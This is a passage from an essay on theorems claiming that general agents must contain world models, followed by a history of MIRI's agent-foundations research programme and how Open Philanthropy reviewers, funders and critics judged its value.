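If the true probability is 0.7, the depth is 201 and the failure rate is 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.05. With a failure rate of 90 per cent, the error could be nearly 0.15, and the depth would have to be 1,801 to bring it back to 0.05. So even an agent that usually does far worse than the optimum must encode an accurate model if it maintains that failure rate over very long sequences. The model may still be inaccurate about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 10 per cent allow an error of about 0.01, as large as the probability itself.

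We can recover the model by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and we don't know this number. We give it the goal of pulling the lever ten times, returning to it after each pull, with the hatch opening either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. The robot has to commit to one alternative with its first action.

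1. We start with a low $k$. The hatch will probably open more often than that, so the robot chooses "more than $k$".
2. We raise $k$ one step at a time. At $k = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so a perfect robot still chooses it.
3. At $k = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, and the robot switches.
4. We subtract a half from the switching point and divide by the number of pulls, which gives an estimate of 0.65.

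With 100 pulls the estimate would be 0.695. In the ten-pull version, a robot with a failure rate of 50 per cent might switch anywhere from 6 to 8, giving estimates between 0.55 and 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole model. The procedure uses only the robot's choices, not its code or memory.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern only the next state. Suppose a lever and a button are equally likely to open the hatch. An agent that only wants the hatch open at the next step can use either, whether the chance of it opening is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so we can't infer that chance from its choice.

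They tested a simplified procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Depth setting | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
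| **50** | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| **600** | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance can be enough. But these agents were built to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of agents designed to learn one. It doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one. Asking about goals deeper than 50 barely helped, probably because the procedure was reproducing the agents' mistakes.

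### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The robot might contain nothing but an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. If the entries were good enough, we could work out the hatch's probability from them even though no part of the robot represented it, much as an astronomer could work out the length of the lunar month from tide tables.

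For some purposes this doesn't matter. The theorem implies that if nobody can learn how some part of the world behaves, nobody can train an agent to be reliably competent at long tasks there, whatever the agent is like inside. Engineers could also use a model extracted from an agent's choices to check its plans.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Brooks denied that agents need explicit representations of the world, but he could accept the theorem, since it establishes only that information about the world is implicit in what the agent does. Programmers can still train an agent without giving it a model or telling it to build one. The word "model" makes the two sides look further apart than they are. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now apply "world model" to predictors of an environment's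 dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

Evidence that an agent uses a model has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study of a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the network's training. This is much better evidence that an agent uses a model than any theorem about behaviour, though it concerns one network and one game.

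In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and make the observer part of the definition. Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer lists combinations of thermostat state and room condition from which the temperature never leaves that range. For each thermostat state, the observer attributes to the thermostat the belief that the room is in one of the conditions listed with that state. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each sensor reading, the new belief allows every condition that is possible given the old belief and the reading. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model.

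The result applies to *E. coli*, if the bacterium regulates anything successfully, but it also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call the doorstop's model trivial, in contrast to that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model. Their theorem can cover every successful regulator because it uses "has a model" in a sense so weak that it shows very little about what goes on inside an agent. The 2025 theorem about goals excludes doorstops because it applies only to agents that are competent at many different tasks.

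### Whether real agents fit the setting

The agents in that theorem see the full state of a finite world whose laws never change. They can also get from any state to any other, whereas a real robot that falls downstairs may be too damaged to try again. Richens and colleagues said it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about the parts of its world it can't see. The title of *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims an extension to that case.

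The goals are a more serious difficulty. An agent that can choose correctly between "at most 7 times out of 10" and "more than 7 times out of 10", for every action in every state, has practically been asked for the probabilities, so it is not very surprising that its answers reveal them. Richens and colleagues point out that the proof needs only a small set of these either-or goals, and they expect that many other sets of tasks would also work. If they could prove this for tasks that people actually give to agents, the theorem would come much closer to answering the informal question. A robot that does housework well may never face a task whose best first step depends on whether a hatch opens seven times in ten or eight, and in that case the theorem gives no reason to think the robot has learned the difference.

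## How a research programme built on formal restatement was judged

Many of the formal versions described so far came from MIRI or from people who attended its workshops. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for several years it mainly publicized the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, most of which restated questions about agents as mathematics. FairBot, the Löbian obstacle and the logical induction criterion all came out of this work. MIRI relied on donors, so people outside MIRI had to decide whether the restating was worth the money, and some published their reasoning.

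### Why MIRI chose mathematics

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained the change of plan to Holden Karnofsky, who later helped decide on grants to MIRI, and to two machine learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Yudkowsky's main argument was that he would trust the next trial after a thousand successes if it was the same kind of trial, but that an AI that has done well in 10,000 simulations faces a different kind when it acts in the real world. He doubted that statistical testing could give anyone even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligent system.

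Part of Muehlhauser's reasoning was that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than questions of strategy did, and more attention from academics. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the right skills for the job. He also doubted both that designers had to build safety in from the beginning and that researchers generally saw an AI's reasoning about itself as an important problem.

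Soares and Fallenstein made the case more fully in MIRI's research agenda. They described an evolutionary search program that was supposed to design an oscillator but instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers. The program would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. They concluded that, beyond good test results, designers of powerful systems need to know exactly which problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Nobody can work on the second part until the system exists, but Soares and Fallenstein thought work on the first could start immediately.

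The researchers chose the agenda's topics by four criteria. A topic had to be one that people could make progress on now, that few others were working on, that would help specifically with making AI safe, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. The first criterion seems to favour exact problems, but several of the agenda's "technical problems" are not exact. One is what, formally, the problem of induction is for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. Another is what sort of reasoning would reflect the fact that an agent may be flawed in dangerous ways. In these cases, the research consisted of finding a formal version of the problem.

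### Looking where the light is

Muehlhauser defended the choice of tractable problems in a 2013 essay about an old joke, in which a drunk looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argued that scientists, unlike the drunk, often get clues about a harder problem by solving an easier one. His example was MIRI's own work. MIRI began with the question of how to ensure that an AI would still serve its purpose after modifying itself many times, and replaced it with the question of how an agent could approve successors like itself despite Löb's theorem. Muehlhauser called this strategy "bait and switch", a name he took from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

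He didn't claim that the two questions were the same. He wrote that after answering the second, MIRI would have to check which parts of the first were left. The first question might also turn out to need no answer, as happened when biologists stopped asking what force distinguishes living from non-living matter.

Another of his examples shows why the checking matters. In the 1980s, cardiologists judged new heart drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, because following patients for ten years would have been slow and expensive. Heartbeat was easy to measure, but patients took the drugs to live longer.

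Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that two FairBots cooperate, gave a different reason for making ideas exact. Writing out the details can show how much is missing from an idea that seems nearly formal already. In 2009 Yudkowsky had written that one step of his decision theory would formally use "a Godelian diagonal", a construction that lets a program or sentence refer to itself, and he treated the problem as solved. When other people wrote the step out, they found that they didn't know what the resulting program would do or how to prove it. According to Slepnev, this led to all the decision theory research that he and others on LessWrong were doing a few years later.

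Slepnev also advised newcomers to stop arguing about whether the assumptions of puzzles like Newcomb's were realistic, and to ask whether the puzzles were interesting on their own terms. Wei Dai asked why he found these puzzles interesting rather than countless others. Slepnev answered that they probably earned him more reputation for his effort than academic mathematics, where hardly anyone would read his papers. Dai replied that Slepnev was then letting the community decide what was interesting. People who wanted to make AI safe couldn't do that, Dai said, and had to argue about assumptions because the assumptions determine whether a puzzle is relevant to their goal.

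Dai also replied to the streetlight essay, agreeing that vague questions allow too many answers and that exact ones can help. But he argued that a vague question doesn't determine which exact question should replace it, and that people who have a neat puzzle may argue about it indefinitely. His example was the Sleeping Beauty problem. An experimenter tosses a coin and wakes Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Philosophers have published dozens of papers on the problem, many defending either a half or a third. Dai thought that most of the papers after the first few contributed nothing to the theory he eventually proposed.

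Dai preferred to collect many vague questions from one area and look for a single idea that answered them all, which is how he arrived at updateless decision theory. A defender of MIRI replied that he could do this only because others had already worked out the puzzles his theory had to explain. Dai accepted that the puzzles had been useful, so by the end they disagreed mainly about when to stop working on them. The defender also said it would be surprising if agents like FairBot proved directly useful for safe AI, but valued them as a possible route to deeper ideas.

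If researchers in established fields had already found most of the easy results, a small outside group would have little chance of finding more. In another essay, Muehlhauser argued that they hadn't, because "theoretical discovery is fairly inefficient". For example, philosophers didn't seriously discuss how to act when unsure which moral theory is right until 1989, although he thought all the necessary ideas had been available in Jeremy Bentham's time. Steinhardt disagreed. Somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he had had as a researcher, and he usually made progress only when a problem required several tools that few people knew. Another reader supported Muehlhauser with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, which needs only first-year college mathematics but appeared about 30 years after the paper that prompted it. Others suspected that old discoveries look easy only in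 hindsight. The exchange consisted almost entirely of examples, and more of them probably wouldn't have settled it.

Muehlhauser mentioned in the same discussion that MIRI had tried to pay the philosopher R. A. Briggs $20,000 to write up its decision theory for philosophers. Briggs gave up because it was too much work. MIRI considered the theory a clear advance, but it was evidently still far from a form philosophers could easily assess.

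### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy, an organisation that recommends large charitable grants, carried out the most thorough outside assessment when deciding whether to give MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. Its staff had found the research hard to evaluate, partly because it often didn't belong to any academic field, so they asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, including an early, unpublished version of logical induction. The fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

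Four technical advisers took part: Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risks there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

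They considered separately how much progress MIRI had made on its problems and how much solving those problems would help:

- On progress, reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared all five results together to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.
- On relevance, the advisers generally didn't think that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

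One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better on the first question than on the second. They had built a version of the chain of successors in software. Their program works in a proof system called HOL and can prove statements about a copy of HOL described inside HOL. The designers still have to choose the length of the chain in advance, and each extra level requires the assumption that one more enormous infinite set exists.

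In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet used their method on a program that updates itself, the application they had in mind.

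One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but wrote that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue", because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. The other adviser considered the paper a meaningful step forward, but expected the problem to disappear for a reasoner that uses probabilities and judges its own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. Both were raising the change-of-subject objection, since they accepted the mathematics but doubted that it addressed a difficulty real systems would have.

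"Inductive Coherence", an earlier MIRI paper on logical uncertainty, did worse. External reviewers asked why the particular series of sentences its definition singled out mattered. They also wanted natural examples in which its algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms didn't. One complained that its authors "do not seem to be thinking about these motivational issues", even though the paper had started from them.

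Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the following year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant so far. Most of the stated reasons had little to do with the five results. Open Philanthropy wasn't confident in its own assessment, and it wanted more people to work on risks from AI. It also gave MIRI credit for describing early on the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and it wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they spent on the review. So the grant is only weak evidence that the reviewers thought the method worked.

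The review has some limitations as a test of the method. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against parts of MIRI's approach in 2013, so they started with views about it, though they had also thought about it for longer than most external reviewers. Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic of the four. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers Christiano might have helped to write, so the reviewers didn't assess FairBot, the original work on the Löbian obstacle, or any of the decision theory.

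### MIRI's answer

Before the review, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, estimated a 20 per cent chance that the external reviewers would think "Inductive Coherence" was good, and an 8 per cent chance that they would think the same of a companion paper about learning from delayed feedback. In his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own.

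He thought the important thing was how the two papers were related. The method in "Inductive Coherence" assigns probabilities that fit the known logical connections between claims. For example, if two claims are known to be incompatible, their probabilities add up to at most 1. The companion paper's method bases probabilities on observed patterns, so after enough digits of π, it assigns equal probability to a 5 and a 3 at some distant position. The simplest ways of achieving these two properties turned out to be incompatible, and the attempt to combine the properties led to logical induction.

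This is a good argument against judging such a programme one paper at a time, since two results that impressed few people led to a much better one. But it only addresses the criticism about progress, because a reviewer who thinks MIRI is working on the wrong problem has no reason to be reassured by good work on it.

On relevance, Soares conceded that he didn't expect advanced AI to be based on logic, and that a principled probabilistic reasoner would probably not have the same trouble with self-reference. MIRI used logic because logicians already had exact ways of writing claims such as "this program outputs 7". But he rejected the argument about rules of thumb. A rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, he argued, and if the ideal method wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either.

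One of the advisers had suggested giving an agent enough axioms for a long but finite chain of successors. Soares replied that this would only treat a symptom. MIRI wasn't planning to build agents that reason in arithmetic. Its researchers imagined designing a safe AI with a computer the size of Jupiter, looked for obstacles that they couldn't overcome even then, and studied those obstacles, hoping to find what was wrong with existing models of reasoning. He compared this to tugging on a loose thread. The researchers relied on mathematical intuition to choose which obstacles to study, and he said this intuition was very hard to convey.

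If Soares is right, the formal version doesn't have to answer the informal question, so the change-of-subject objection is much weaker. But outsiders then have very little basis for judging the choice of problem, because they can't compare it with real systems and don't share the intuition that led to it. Soares hoped that judging would become easier as MIRI solved its problems or failed to. One critic wrote on a forum that MIRI assured people experts would be persuaded if they gave it enough time, but that this didn't easily justify spending $2 million a year.

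Soares also listed questions that he thought MIRI's unusual methods had answered. One was whether some simple, principled rule makes more money than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and more than evidential decision theory in cases like the smoking lesion. Schwarz and MacAskill could accept that such a rule exists without changing their minds, because they deny that a rule's average winnings determine which act is rational. The precise question here already assumes one side of the dispute that led people to ask the informal question.

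### A larger grant and remaining doubts

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the first grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), an important reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

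The favourable review didn't settle the question of relevance. Open Philanthropy wrote that, on balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research's value. It now had a stronger case only for believing that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". MIRI reported in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that its funder might give even more, but didn't want to provide over half of its funding. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) recorded another $2,652,500 over two years. Funders can reasonably support research they expect to fail if its success would be valuable enough, so the larger grants don't show that Open Philanthropy had been persuaded of the research's value.

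Dewey published his own view in 2017, when he was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed versions of MIRI's argument, without much success, so he gave a simple one. On this version, advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and after some point people may be unable to correct it. If its designers have no satisfying account of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should find such an account first. In a reply, MIRI called this a decent summary.

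This argument supports basic research into reasoning in general, without reference to Löb's theorem or any other particular obstacle. Dewey thought basic research had an outstanding record in other sciences. He also agreed that existing accounts, such as causal decision theory and Solomonoff induction, were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. But he doubted whether a satisfying account would help people building AI systems.

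He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design an AI system or fix one. Two very accomplished researchers told him that AIXI, an idealized agent based on Solomonoff induction, had inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. Engineers would also have to approximate any such theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how it works or how it might fail.

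Dewey's second concern was that few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. Researchers had taken an interest in other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to design an AI that accepts correction, so he didn't think MIRI's distance from universities could explain their lack of interest in this work. He put the chance that the research would significantly help people build safe AI at about 20 per cent, assuming that it matured and that people did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after considering the alternatives, especially training systems to reason from human examples and feedback.

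Dewey judged the decision theory differently. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward for philosophy. Few philosophers had become advocates of it either, but here he blamed social dynamics and poor communication. He treated the two cases differently because a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had spoken well of it, and because he knew of no good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill published their objections over the next two years, which weakens the second reason. Dewey's confidence in the decision theory is consistent with his doubts about its use, since a theory can advance philosophy without helping engineers.

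### Whether there is a theory to find

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned an assumption behind the programme that he called "realism about rationality", roughly the belief that rationality and intelligence have a simple and powerful theory. He thought intelligence was probably more like biological fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum exactly and derive precise laws about it. Fitness is a useful concept too, but an animal's fitness depends on countless details of its body and surroundings that no short formula captures. If intelligence is similar, a formal version of it could be exact and have interesting theorems but still leave out most of what makes real agents succeed.

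*Plausible cases for HRAD work* tries to identify what someone would have to believe to make this research the main priority ("HRAD" stands for "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for most of it). One reader pointed out that a person could support the work without holding any of the beliefs described. They could take the questions that people will probably have to answer eventually, pick those they can already state and work on, and prefer the ones that would help with other questions and wouldn't bring powerful AI sooner. This reasoning doesn't depend on how simple the final theory will be, but it does assume that someone can tell in advance which questions will matter, a point on which the reviewers and MIRI had disagreed.

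In 2022, Vanessa Kosoy, whose work was among the five results in the 2016 review, questioned Yudkowsky about his explanation of why MIRI chose the problems it did. She asked whether he meant that the tractable problems were practice for harder ones and, if so, why MIRI hadn't moved on to the harder ones. Or did he mean that MIRI chose them out of despair, because it had a slightly better chance with them even though the answer probably lay elsewhere? If so, she asked why he had been so pessimistic from the start.

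Kosoy thought the record of the past century was encouraging. Mathematicians had started from imprecise ideas, with little data to guide them, and had produced utility theory, game theory, the Church–Turing thesis, information theory, complexity theory and Solomonoff induction. She saw these as early parts of a theory of rational agents, so completing the theory would have precedent. She acknowledged that there might not be enough time.

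These precedents make it harder to dismiss the whole enterprise, but they are all famous successes, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. The list is also open to dispute, since it includes Solomonoff induction, which Muehlhauser used as a cautionary example. The same mathematics can count as great progress towards a theory of prediction and as a failed answer to the philosophical question.

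Kosoy concluded that looking under the streetlight, where problems are tractable, had helped MIRI define questions such as Newcomb's problem, trust in a successor, and cooperation between agents that reason alike, but she didn't think the solutions would be found there. The five-and-ten agent and the Löbian obstacle fit this view fairly well. Both showed clearly what earlier theories lacked, and in both cases people are still looking for a satisfactory replacement.

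### Later work

MIRI gradually moved away from the programme. In 2016 it added a second research agenda, on machine learning. In 2018 it announced new lines of research and kept most of them private, and in 2020 it reported that they hadn't gone as well as it had hoped. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders had come to think that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This decision is weak evidence about whether the formal problems were good ones, since a sound approach can still be too slow.

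Others have continued the work. Demski, who co-wrote "Inductive Coherence", was still studying trust between an agent and its later selves in 2025. Kosoy has developed a theory of learning called infra-Bayesianism, for agents whose world is too complicated to match any of the hypotheses they consider. She says that such agents learn to do as well in repeated versions of Newcomb's problem as they would by following functional decision theory. This holds for a wide class of similar problems that meet a fairness condition, which excludes some cases where a predictor reacts to what the agent would do in a situation that never comes up.

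Kosoy also claims a result about repeated games. If Bill and Rose play their game repeatedly, mutual defection is one of several equilibria, so proving that two learners reach an equilibrium doesn't show that they cooperate. She says that her agents reach outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse, which rules out a payoff of 1 each. The claim depends on assumptions about the learning algorithm that she doesn't yet fully understand, and she hadn't written out a complete proof when she described it.

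Somebody asked Kosoy why she was studying repeated games when the original puzzle was about a single game. She answered that repetition is the simplest way to let an agent gather evidence, and that repeated games are hard enough to be a natural place to start. She hopes to extend the results to players who meet only once and can read each other's source code. FairBot's designers built in an understanding of what its opponent's code means, but Kosoy's agents would have to learn this by playing many different opponents. She says she has only vague ideas about how that would work.

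Dai has become less hopeful, and isn't optimistic that anyone will solve decision theory definitively. He remains interested in it, partly because it bears on other intellectual puzzles and on the foundations of human rationality. He also finds it more tractable than questions such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience, because a decision theory has to solve many problems at once, which should make real progress easier to recognize. He admitted that the lack of clear evidence of progress in recent years could count against this view.
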